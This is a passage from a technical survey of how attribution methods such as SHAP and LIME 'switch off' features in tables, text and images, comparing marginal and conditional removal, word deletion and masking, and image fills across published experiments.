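Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Their example against marginal removal is a table with two independent columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a third, $x_3 = x_1 x_2$, of the kind analysts often add to help a model. Suppose a case has the values 2, 3 and 6. Switching off $x_3$ by marginal removal keeps the 2 and the 3 but replaces the 6 with a value from another row, perhaps −0.5. In every row of the training data, the third column is the product of the other two, so there is little reason to trust the model's output for this one. Someone can also exploit such unfamiliar inputs to build a model that misleads these explainers.

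Sundararajan and Najmi's first objection to conditional removal is the amount of estimation it requires. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets $S$, and each needs its own conditional distribution. They show that the obvious shortcut, averaging over the training rows that match the case on the features in $S$, fails when each of the case's values is unique in the data. Conditioning on any one of those values then leaves only the case itself, so every feature receives the same score regardless of the model. A tiny amount of noise in the columns is enough to cause this. They also tried accepting near matches, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, and found that the attributions depended on the tolerance.

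One alternative is to assume that the data follow a particular distribution, such as a multivariate normal, and to calculate the conditional distributions from it. The explanation then also depends on this model of the data, which may itself be wrong.

Conditional attributions also depend on which columns the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues consider a table with columns A and B, then add C, an exact copy of B. To apply their formulas to an example, suppose A and B are independent fair coin flips and the model returns 1 only if both are 1. For a case where every column is 1, the conditional attributions with two columns are 0.375 each. With the copy included, A gets about 0.417, while B and C get about 0.167 each. The copy adds no information, yet A's score rises, and B and C together score less than B did before. Two fairness audits of effectively the same function could therefore produce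 different numbers.

Conditional removal can give credit to a column that is not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the columns being explained, conditional removal gave it credit, although the model did not use it. They suggest that this might help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive characteristic its developers left out, though they say ordinary correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins. Conditional removal cannot show which column the model uses. In the two-column example, it gives (0.25, 0.25) whether the model returns $x_1$, $x_2$ or the average of the two.

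### True to the model or true to the data

As a compromise, Chen and colleagues propose using marginal removal when an explanation should be "true to the model", as for a rejected loan applicant, and conditional removal when it should be "true to the data", as for a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response.

Another result from their gene experiment weakens the second half. With a sparse model, conditional removal had recovered more of the true genes than marginal removal. Chen and colleagues then trained an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares its coefficients among correlated genes, and explained it with marginal removal. This also recovered more of the true genes than marginal removal had with the sparse model, and they judged the two solutions similarly effective. Conditional removal took six hours to calculate on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.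 So the biologist needed only some way to spread credit among correlated genes, which a different model could provide without conditional removal.

Calling conditional attributions "true to the data" is also an overstatement. They are computed by averaging the model's outputs, so they cannot reveal a relationship that the model failed to learn. They can also give credit to a gene that has no effect on the drug response but tends to be active together with one that does. A biologist would still need an experiment to establish which genes affect the response.

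The first half of the compromise has a different problem, which $g$ illustrates. "True to the model" could mean true to the program on every input it accepts, or only on inputs that occur. The scores (3, −2.5) are true in the first sense, but an applicant whose two columns must always be equal needs the second and would learn nothing useful from these scores. Conditional removal uses only inputs that occur, but it gives half the credit to a column that may have no effect on the output.

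The two rules give the same result when the features are independent. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest re-expressing a model's inputs as independent factors where possible, which removes the need to choose between the rules.

### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which rule is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the conditional version "has become standard" and sets the marginal one aside, although KernelSHAP still uses marginal removal by default. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice "a source of controversy" and compares both versions on four prediction tasks from US census data. It also lists Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues under "interventional", another name for marginal removal, although both groups argue against that method, which suggests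 that the names confuse specialists too.

Some recent work makes conditional removal more practical. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) tested how much explanations of two neural networks changed between runs on a diabetes dataset. Over five runs, the three highest-ranked features were the same in 83.9% of comparisons for conditional removal and 77.0% for marginal removal. However, the conditional method used the same 313 training rows each time, while the marginal method drew a new set of 100 background rows, which may explain part of the gap. Repeatable scores can also be wrong, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that two existing software packages give no confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importance scores.

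Other proposals use known relationships between columns. *RelShap* (2026) handles tables in which one column determines another. Suppose the first column is a district from 1 to 8 and the second is the region from 1 to 4 that contains it. All districts are equally common, and the model adds the two numbers. For district 8 in region 4, marginal removal attributes 3.5 to the district and 1.5 to the region. RelShap fills in the region whenever the district is on, which changes the attributions to 4.25 and 0.75. Half of the region's credit moves to the district because the district determines the region. When only the region is on, RelShap draws the district from the whole dataset, so it uses the dependency in one direction only.

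Asymmetric Shapley values use causal order instead. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), a feature can be on only if the features that causally precede it are on. Combined with conditional removal, this gives (0.5, 0) in the two-column example if $x_1$ comes first and (0, 0.5) if $x_2$ does, even though $f$ reads only $x_1$. The scores then show where the information came from rather than which input the program used. The method also requires prior causal knowledge, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation. Under marginal removal, the order makes no difference for $f$, but for $g$, putting $x_1$ first changes the attributions from (3, −2.5) to (5.5, −5). The claim in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* that order makes no difference under marginal removal therefore doesn't hold for every model.

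Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the most convincing explanation of why the dispute has lasted. They define several ways a feature can be irrelevant and treat them as answers to different scientific questions, whereas others treat them as rival estimates of one quantity. By their definitions, $x_2$ is irrelevant as an input to $f$, because changing it never changes the output. It is relevant as a predictor when nothing else is known, because it then predicts the output perfectly, but it is irrelevant once $x_1$ is known. A single number can't represent all three results. Sarpong and Commey accordingly ask researchers to state the assumptions behind their attributions, including the choice of $v(S)$.

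### LIME's bins

LIME's rule for numerical columns differs from all three. It counts a component as on while the value stays in the same range as the case's value. The ranges are usually quartiles, each holding a quarter of the training data. If the case is a 40-year-old and the range runs from 37 to 48, age is on for a copy aged 45 and off for copies aged 20 and 80.

Sokol and Flach point out that this loses information twice. Binning discards the exact value, and masking then merges all the other bins into a single "off". The second loss is worse for a linear surrogate. Suppose a model uses only income and predicts a risk of 0.9 for low incomes, 0.5 for middle incomes and 0.1 for high incomes, and LIME explains its prediction for a person with a middle income. The coefficient for income is the average output when income is on minus the average when it is off. If the "off" copies have equal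 numbers of low and high incomes, the coefficient is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, even though income alone determines the risk. It becomes −0.2 if three quarters of those copies have low incomes, and +0.2 if three quarters have high incomes.

Sokol and Flach showed that, in general, a linear surrogate's coefficients depend on how many sampled points fall in each group of merged bins and on the model's average output there. If the surrogate has no constant term, only the bin boundaries around the case matter. Moving the others has no effect as long as these counts and averages stay the same. Someone could therefore change an explanation just by sampling more points from some bins, without changing the model or the case.

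Sokol and Flach recommend replacing both the quartiles and the linear surrogate with a decision tree, which places its cuts where the predictions change. In a test on house prices, a tree with 80 regions grouped similar prices better than quartiles did with 441. That test used the recorded prices instead of a model's predictions, so it shows that trees can place cuts well but not that the resulting explanations are more faithful. They also suggest drawing sample points from the original columns and binning them afterwards, which removes the need to make up a number for each "off" bin.

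### A test with binned ages

Analysts often bin a column themselves before giving it to a model. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how this affects LIME and SHAP explanations. Patel trained a random forest of 200 decision trees on UCI Adult, a table of 1994 US census data, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel then kept the forest fixed and replaced every age with the midpoint of its bin. Patel did this in six ways, using three, five or ten bins with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bins of equal width, everyone younger than about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2.

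Patel ran both explainers on the same 120 people in every version, using three random seeds for KernelSHAP and five for LIME. For the main comparison, Patel turned off LIME's own binning because it would have binned the original ages too. Both methods rely on random sampling, so their scores change somewhat between runs. Patel measured this noise by rerunning each explainer on the original ages, then compared it with the change that binning caused in age's attribution.

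| Bins for age | KernelSHAP: change relative to noise | LIME: change relative to noise | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's scores changed by more than the noise in all six versions, but LIME's did so in only two. Where LIME's ratio is below 1, a small effect of binning could still be real, because the runs with binned and original ages shared their random seeds. However, a user who compared two ordinary LIME runs could not tell that effect from noise. LIME's scores also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as KernelSHAP's between runs on the same person.

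KernelSHAP's scores mostly changed without a change in the decision. Depending on the version, 45% to 94% of people had an unusually large change in the attribution of age but kept the same predicted class. The ranking of the features hardly changed, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100% in every version. A user who wanted only a shortlist of important features would have noticed nothing, but someone who had to tell an applicant how much age counted would have given a different figure.

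Patel showed that KernelSHAP's scores for the forest with binned ages are exactly those it gives the original forest when the person's age and the replacement ages are binned first. With three bins of equal width, a 20-year-old becomes a 29-year-old, and only three ages can replace the person's age when that feature is off. Binning changes both the "on" value and the "off" values, so the score should change too, and this change doesn't show that KernelSHAP is the less reliable method.

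LIME's smaller response has several possible explanations, and Patel's design cannot separate them. With binning off, LIME reports a slope, and a shift in the output can change the surrogate's constant without changing that slope. A straight line fitted across several bins also smooths out the steps between them, and LIME's noise may hide an effect of similar size. All the figures come from one column, one dataset and one type of model, so the ratios may be quite different for others.

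## What happens when words are removed from text

Text looks like the easiest case for LIME and SHAP. Unlike a value in a table row, a word can be deleted without choosing a baseline value to replace it. Deleting "dull" from "a dull film" leaves ordinary English. Many text models accept input of any length, so they can process the shorter text. People can also read it and judge whether it still makes sense, which is hard to do with a row of altered numbers.

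### What deletion changes besides content

Deleting a word can change what the other words mean. In "not only funny but clever", "only" expresses no opinion, but deleting it leaves "not funny but clever", which contradicts the original. An explainer would probably assign positive sentiment to "only", because removing it makes "not" apply to "funny". The shorter phrase is still fluent, so a readable text doesn't guarantee that the deletion was neutral.

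Removing more words makes text less grammatical. *RMCW* (2026), a paper on watermarks for machine-written text, shows part of a news report with about a fifth of its words deleted at random. One sentence begins "Sunni militants the north-eastern Iraqi city of Erbil", with no verb. Many content words survive, but the missing articles, prepositions and connecting words break the grammar. LIME deletes about half of the distinct words on average, so its typical copy is more damaged than this example.

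Deletion also moves the words that remain. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most track each token's position. Deleting "only" moves "funny" from third place to second and "clever" from fifth to fourth. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, avoided deletion for this reason when they tested explanations of the language model Llama 3.1-8B. They also noted that the software would have to split the shortened text into tokens again.

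LIME removes every copy of a word at once and gives them all a single score, even when the copies play different roles. In the sentence "the plot is not good but the cast is good", the first "good" is part of a criticism and the second is part of praise. Switching off "good" removes both, leaving "the plot is not but the cast is".

Deletion can also remove less information than intended. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) reports that a language model could restore texts after parts of them were deleted. The texts were recoverable under all four character-deletion rules tested, as long as at least 70% of the characters remained. A model that can work out a missing word from its neighbours still has the information, even though the mask marks the word as off.

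### Five ways to switch off a word

Hase and colleagues compared five removal rules for text. The table shows what each one does to "not only funny but clever" when "only" is switched off.

| Removal rule | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "not funny but clever" |
| MASK token | "not MASK funny but clever" |
| Zero vector | All five words, with zeros in place of the numbers that represent "only" |
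| Attention mask | All five words, but no other word can draw on "only" |
| Averaging over substitutes | Complete phrases such as "not just funny but clever" and "not very funny but clever", weighted by their probability |

Some researchers use another special token in place of MASK, usually the unknown-word token or the padding token. The unknown-word token stands for words outside the model's vocabulary, and the padding token fills up short texts when a model processes several texts together.

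A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The zero vector rule acts after this step, setting every number in the removed token's embedding to zero. As with a zero in a table, the model does not necessarily treat this as an absence.

The attention mask works further inside the model. BERT and most later language models are transformers, networks that update their representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens. Let $s_{ij}$ be the relevance score that the model computes for token $j$ when it updates token $i$. The weight of $j$ in the mixture is

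$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k m_k\, e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for a token that is on and 0 for a token that is off. A token that is off gets no weight, the remaining weights still add up to one, and every other token keeps its position. The rule has to apply in every layer of the network. Otherwise a neighbouring token could pick up the word's content early on and pass it along.

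Averaging is the text version of conditional removal. A second language model proposes words for the gap, and the explainer averages the classifier's output over them. If word $i$ is off and $x_{-i}$ is the rest of the text,

$$v = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w),$$

where $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is the probability of word $w$ in the gap. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so researchers shorten the sum. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, used the ten likeliest substitutes, which covered between 81% and 92% of the probability on their three datasets.

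### Which rule disturbs BERT least

Hase and colleagues tested the five rules on BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same design but trained differently. In the SST-2 task, the model classifies sentences and phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. In SNLI, it decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained each model with ten random seeds, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. They removed the same tokens under every rule, so any difference in accuracy between rules had to come from the rules themselves.

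The attention mask and the MASK token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On film reviews, deletion, which is LIME's usual rule, was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa, and the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than MASK for BERT. Averaging over substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule, although it is the only one of the five rules designed to give the classifier complete sentences.

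Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of how similar the reduced inputs are to the model's training data. This is reasonable for the four rules that only remove words, but less convincing for averaging. With a perfect language model and a perfect classifier, averaging would give the best prediction that the remaining words allow. Its poor result therefore suggests that the substitutes were bad. When 80% of a sentence is gone, the language model has to generate most of the classifier's input, and the classifier may classify the generated sentence correctly even when its answer is wrong for the original.

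MASK might also do well here because BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019, were trained on text that contained the symbol many times. Most current language models are instead trained to predict the next token, without the symbol, so the ranking may not carry over to them.

### One word or half the words

The effect of the removal rule depends on how many words are removed. Pham and colleagues measured this for BERT-based classifiers on film reviews, e-SNLI (SNLI with human explanations) and MultiRC (a reading test with about 299 tokens per example). On intact texts, the classifiers' accuracy was 87.83% for film reviews, 90.92% for e-SNLI and 69.10% for MultiRC. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost when words were removed.

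| Change to the text | Film reviews | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| LIME's copies, with about half the tokens deleted | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Replacing a single word with a plausible one was at most 1.3 points better than deleting it. Pham and colleagues conclude that a text with one word missing is not strange enough to need repair, which contradicts the assumption behind much of the work on realistic substitutes. Broken grammar is therefore a small problem for an explainer that deletes one word at a time, at least with classifiers like these.

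The film-review classifier lost more accuracy on LIME's copies, but part of that loss comes from missing information rather than from the strangeness of the text. A review without the word "dull", for example, may give no sign of the reviewer's opinion. The classifier was still right about 71% of the time on these copies, compared with 50% for guessing, so the outputs that LIME fits its surrogate to are degraded but far from random.

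### Words that the context gives away

Averaging over substitutes works poorly when the language model can guess the removed word, and better language models would make this worse. Pham and colleagues examined, for example, the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", paired with "A group of people prepare cars for racing". The right answer is "contradiction", mainly because of the balloons. But when "hot" is removed, BERT fills the gap with "hot" again with a probability of 0.9997, so the average comes almost entirely from the original sentence.

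The effect is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the probability that the language model gives to the original word, and let $\bar f$ be the classifier's average output over the other candidates. The word's attribution is

$$f(x) - v = (1-p)\big(f(x) - \bar f\big).$$

Since $f(x)$ and $\bar f$ are probabilities, the absolute value of the score cannot exceed $1-p$. The limit is 0.0003 for "hot", 0.012 for "air" and 0.037 for "balloons". These limits depend only on the language model, so they hold for any classifier. The published method, input marginalisation, compares log odds instead of probabilities, but Pham and colleagues found the same pattern with it. They replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times, and the three words' scores stayed near zero each time.

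BERT guessed the missing word correctly about 49% of the time in film reviews, 60% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC. Plain deletion tests favour methods that delete words. On four measures that did not depend on those tests, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that averaging over BERT's suggested replacements was better than deleting the word.

Whether a near-zero score for "hot" is wrong depends on the question, as with the two equal columns in a table. The score misleads someone who wants to know which words the classifier used, but "hot" does add no information beyond the other words.

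Part of the problem comes from removing one word at a time. If "hot", "air" and "balloons" are all removed, the language model can no longer reliably predict that the sentence is about balloons, and the phrase can get a high score. A Shapley value includes such cases and would give each word some credit. Pham and colleagues suggest that averaging may be more useful for phrases than for single words.

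Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, brought averaging to models that generate text. They let the same model supply the substitutes and the response. A next-token model only gives probabilities for what comes next, so they used Bayes' rule to find out what could fill a gap in the middle. The probability of a candidate is proportional to its probability after the earlier words, multiplied by the probability of the later words once the candidate is in place. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio

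$$\frac{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{whole prompt})}{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with that token unknown})}.$$

Shilpika and colleagues tried this on seven prompts and eight models, all tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Near-zero scores again fell mostly on tokens that were easy to predict from context. They consider this a good sign, because they think that when a model has learned its training data well, few tokens should be both hard to predict and irrelevant to the response. They found more such tokens in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

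One of their cases shows how odd the components can become. Llama-3.2-1B split the word "Passage" into "Pass" and "age", and "age" got a negative score because the model preferred "entence" there. Replacing "age" with "entence" made the prompt begin with "Passentence", and the model gave a more coherent answer than before. The score reflected something true about the model, but it's hard to see what an ordinary user could do with it.

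### Giving LIME realistic sentences

Deleting many words damages a text more than deleting one, so realistic substitutes should help LIME more than they help methods that remove a single word at a time. Pham and colleagues tested this by having BERT fill each gap in LIME's altered copies of the text. They used only BERT's most likely word for each gap, because averaging over all combinations of possible words would have taken far too long.

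In the retraining test, they removed the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that an explanation ranked highest, trained new classifiers on the remaining text and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy means the explanation had found more informative words. LIME with substitutes did slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME. They also compared the explanations with words that people had highlighted as important in film reviews, and here the substitutes did not help. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.568 for ordinary LIME and 0.557 with substitutes. Training BERT further on film reviews left the score with substitutes at 0.557.

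Neither result directly shows whether the explanations became more faithful. People highlight words that would persuade a person, but a classifier may use others. Retraining, as in the test with sixteen columns, measures the information in the features, not what the original classifier relied on. The gain on the retraining tests is encouraging, but it is small and comes from one dataset and one old type of model.

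*LIME-LLM* (2026) extends the idea by using a large language model to write one fluent text for each mask. The model fills the gaps either with neutral wording or with wording meant to bring the text close to a different label. The paper reports more faithful and stable explanations than those from LIME and SHAP. Fluent text is more familiar to the classifier, but someone still has to choose what it should say, and that choice changes what "off" means. Suppose a classifier gives "a good film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, "a recent film" 0.55 and "a bad film" 0.05. The attribution of "good" is then 0.40 against the neutral wording and 0.90 against the opposite wording.

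### Models that learned to predict the next word

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, examined two versions of Gemma-2b, a small next-token model from Google. They had trained one on the classification task. The other was the standard instruction-tuned version, which follows plain-language requests but was not trained on this task.

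They first measured the negative log-likelihood of 200 ordinary film-review sentences under each version. This value is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. They set a threshold that only 1% of these sentences exceeded. Then they removed the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method had ranked highest and counted how many of the altered texts exceeded the threshold. The ranges below cover three attribution methods.

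| Removal rule | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Gemma trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| MASK token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Attention mask | 63–81% | 0% |
| Substitutes written by another model | 1–11% | 0–2% |

For the instruction-tuned version, nearly every text with a MASK token counted as out-of-distribution, as did most texts produced with the attention mask. These had been the two best rules for BERT. The results of deletion varied a great deal with the attribution method that chose the words.

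The low figures for the other version are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that training on one task weakens a model's general knowledge of language, which it needs to detect odd text. A model that no longer detects broken text may still misclassify it, so the right-hand column is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The texts with substitutes were familiar to Gemma but far from neutral, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had trained the other model to write words that would reverse the classification.

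*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a likely reason for the difference between BERT and Gemma. The model in that paper learned by restoring masked tokens at every position, so MASK came to represent "no information at this position". Next-token models have no trained symbol of this kind. According to the paper, they never learned to treat states such as zero embeddings and padding tokens as an absence.

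Researchers have not agreed on how to remove words for these models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked words in their study of 50 open language models, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, and stated that masking adds no out-of-distribution artefacts. This claim is hard to reconcile with the result for Gemma. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ruled out masking for next-token models because it led to degenerate outputs. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words with the padding token, and *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces them with blank spaces. Two explanations of the same model can therefore differ because the researchers removed words in different ways.

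### Deletion in newer language models

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice of removal rule can matter. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts, which is close to marginal removal in a table. In their example, the explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive" from "a gorgeous witty seductive movie". The model's score for "positive" was 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. Deletion left "gorgeous seductive", which scored 0.72 and kept 79% of that difference. Replacement gave "gorgeous a seductive an", which scored 0.61 and kept only 39%.

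Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared each explanation's tokens with 50 random sets of the same size and counted how often the explanation did better. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, explanations based on the model's attention weights beat the random sets 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. On long film reviews, the rate was higher under replacement (91.8%) than under deletion (71.3%). For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, both rules gave about 77%. Across 28 combinations of model and task, changing the rule moved five across the 55% threshold that they use for positive evidence. The removal rule therefore often makes little difference, but nobody can tell in advance when it will matter.

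Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used much newer models, among them Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted whole classes of words, such as all nouns, from pairs of sentences like those in SNLI. To compare models with different starting points, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that survived:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{reduced}} - c}{s_{\text{complete}} - c},$$

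where $s$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Seven of the eight language models answered directly, without reasoning first. Without nouns, they kept between 36% and 70% on a dataset called MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose authors had tried to write sentences that fool models.

The difference comes from cues in the wording. In MNLI, a second sentence containing a negation often contradicts the first, and negations remain when the nouns are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis confirmed this with 368 new sentence pairs that no model could have seen in training. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on pairs written in the style of MNLI than on pairs without the cues. The advantage reversed when the function words were removed instead. High accuracy on a reduced text may therefore reflect cues in the remaining words rather than an ability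 to handle missing ones. The experiment also supports the use of deletion, because removing words revealed what the models relied on even though the texts were badly broken.

Deleting words also pushed the models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the intact MNLI pairs and to 87% of the pairs without nouns. Judged by its plain answers, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted the average score of each answer before picking the highest, to remove any constant preference, it kept 49%. Much of the apparent damage was therefore a shift towards one label rather than a lost ability to tell the pairs apart.

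This resembles missingness bias, but part of it may be the right response to lost information, as with the tumour scans. An explainer cannot separate the bias from the appropriate response. Suppose a model's score for a ten-word text falls by 0.05 for each word removed, whichever word it is. A linear surrogate fits these outputs perfectly and gives every word, including "the", an attribution of 0.05.

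None of these experiments directly tests LIME or KernelSHAP on a current large model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed one class of words at a time, while LIME removes random words, and the Gemma result comes from a single small model. No one seems to have repeated the BERT and RoBERTa comparison of five rules on large instruction-tuned models yet. Outsiders could not run the full comparison on models available only over the internet, because the zero vector and the attention mask require access to the model's internals. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not return scores for their answers, so LIME would have to fit its surrogate to labels alone.

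The least is known about models that reason before they answer. The study included only one, Grok 4.7, tested on 400 items per task. It was also the only model that kept about as much of its performance on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Such a model might infer the missing words before it answers, in which case deleting a word would do little to switch that feature off.

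## What happens when content is removed from images, and how this differs from text

Deleting part of a photograph, unlike deleting a word, leaves a gap, and many image models cannot process an image with a gap. The explainer has to fill the gap with something, and the model responds to whatever is put there.

### Why an image cannot have a hole

To a model, a photograph is a grid of numbers, normally three for each pixel. A convolutional network, the standard kind of image model for most of the 2010s, slides small filters across this grid. Each filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by fixed weights and adds up the products, so it needs a number at every position. Switching off part of an image therefore means painting over it. If $x$ is the original image and $r$ is a filler image, the altered copy is

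$$h_x(z) = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot r,$$

where $m$ is the mask $z$ spread out over the pixels, with a one for every pixel that stays on, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Setting a pixel to zero to leave it out can create a strong signal, even though zero times any weight is zero, because many filters respond to differences between neighbours. Take a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. On a strip of clear sky with the values 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, it returns 0, 0 and 0. If the explainer sets the third pixel to zero, the filter returns 0, −0.8 and 0.8.

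Many networks first subtract the average colour of their training images, so a pixel value of zero then stands for that average rather than black. For ImageNet, the average is a medium grey.

### Segments and fills

Explainers rarely switch off single pixels. LIME groups pixels into segments called super-pixels, usually with an algorithm such as quick shift, and the segments' borders tend to follow edges in the picture. One segment may cover half a dog's ear and another a patch of snow. Sokol and Flach say that people usually get more meaningful segments by drawing them by hand or using object-recognition software.

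They show that the colour used to fill switched-off segments can matter a lot. In their example, a classifier labelled a photograph "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They then switched off every segment but one. The probability was still 77% when they filled each switched-off segment with its own mean colour, which they describe as LIME's method, but it was 9% when they painted those segments black.

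The mean-colour version still looks like a dog, because neighbouring segments have slightly different colours and the borders between them trace its outline. A segment that is already one colour, such as a blurred background, hardly changes. With smaller segments, the fill removes even less, because nearby pixels tend to be alike. An explainer can only divide changes in the output among the segments, and here replacing almost the whole picture changes the output by 6 percentage points with one fill and 74 with the other.

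Black hides the content better, but using it assumes that the classifier does not associate black with any class. The 9% doesn't show whether this is true. If one segment contains little evidence of a dog, a good classifier should score it low, but the black area may also have lowered the probability.

Other fills have similar problems. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that the average colour of a dataset barely alters a pixel that is already close to it, and that blurring may leave the information in place. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much each fill leaves behind. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the gaps and had a classifier identify the species. It was right for 92.3% of the intact photographs, 26.4% when the birds were blurred,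 13.3% when they were replaced with grey, 8.9% with a generated background and 4.4% with random noise. When they blurred entire photographs from a broader collection, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

A low score in the bird test doesn't prove that removing the bird had no other effect. Reeds or pine branches are evidence about the species, so a good classifier should do better than chance without the bird. Noise may have scored lowest because it also stopped the classifier from using the surroundings. Researchers have not settled on one fill. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which explains predictions through concepts such as "smiling", uses seven, including white, a shift in hue, and noise followed by blur.

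### What black squares do to a convolutional network

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how blacking out parts of an image changes a network's predictions. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, then recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, as they blacked out more and more squares.

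The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were blacked out. With half of the squares blacked out, its predictions across the collection were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Sridhar and colleagues later measured this missingness bias on medical data. Lost information is a poor explanation for the bias here. Unlike the tumour scans, ImageNet has no common class that would be the best guess when information is missing, so losing information should not make a model predict mazes more often.

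The network's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues started with the least salient squares, which mostly lie in the background. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Using the average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel had much the same effect. Blur reduced the bias, but people could still roughly tell what an entirely blurred photograph showed. Using very large squares also reduced the bias. Irregular segments produced it too, and it appeared in other convolutional networks.

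Next, they ran LIME on the network with eight fill colours, which they made by setting red, green and blue each to nothing or to full strength. Eight colours form 28 pairs. For each pair, they compared the sets $A$ and $B$ of the highest-scoring squares by their Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two random sets of 20 squares out of 196 share about two squares, for a similarity of about 0.05. The explanations for different colours agreed only slightly more than random ones did. Some of the disagreement may be LIME's own noise, since it had to estimate 196 coefficients from only 1,000 altered copies.

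They also ran a top-k test on the network, removing the $k$ highest-ranked squares and checking whether the prediction changed. They compared four rankings: one from LIME's explanation of the network itself, one from its explanation of an identical network trained with another seed, one from its explanation of a different type of model, and one chosen at random. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate. Blackening almost any squares changed the prediction, so the test could not have identified a good explanation, and its result doesn't show that LIME's explanation was worthless.

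When Jain and colleagues trained the same type of network on photographs with half of the squares black, the network's own explanation did better than the other three. This supports their diagnosis, although the retrained network is different from the original.

### Dropping squares from a transformer

The "different type of model" was a vision transformer, which applies the design of BERT and later language models to images. A transformer works on a set of tokens, and the set can have any size. An explainer can therefore leave part of an image out:

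1. Cut the image into 196 squares.
2. Turn each square into a token, and add a code for its position in the image.
3. Discard the tokens of the squares that are off.
4. Pass the remaining tokens through the attention layers, which produce the class.

Deleting a word moves the later words to earlier positions, but when an explainer drops the fiftieth square of an image, the fifty-first keeps its position code. Token dropping is therefore closer to using an attention mask on text than to deleting words.

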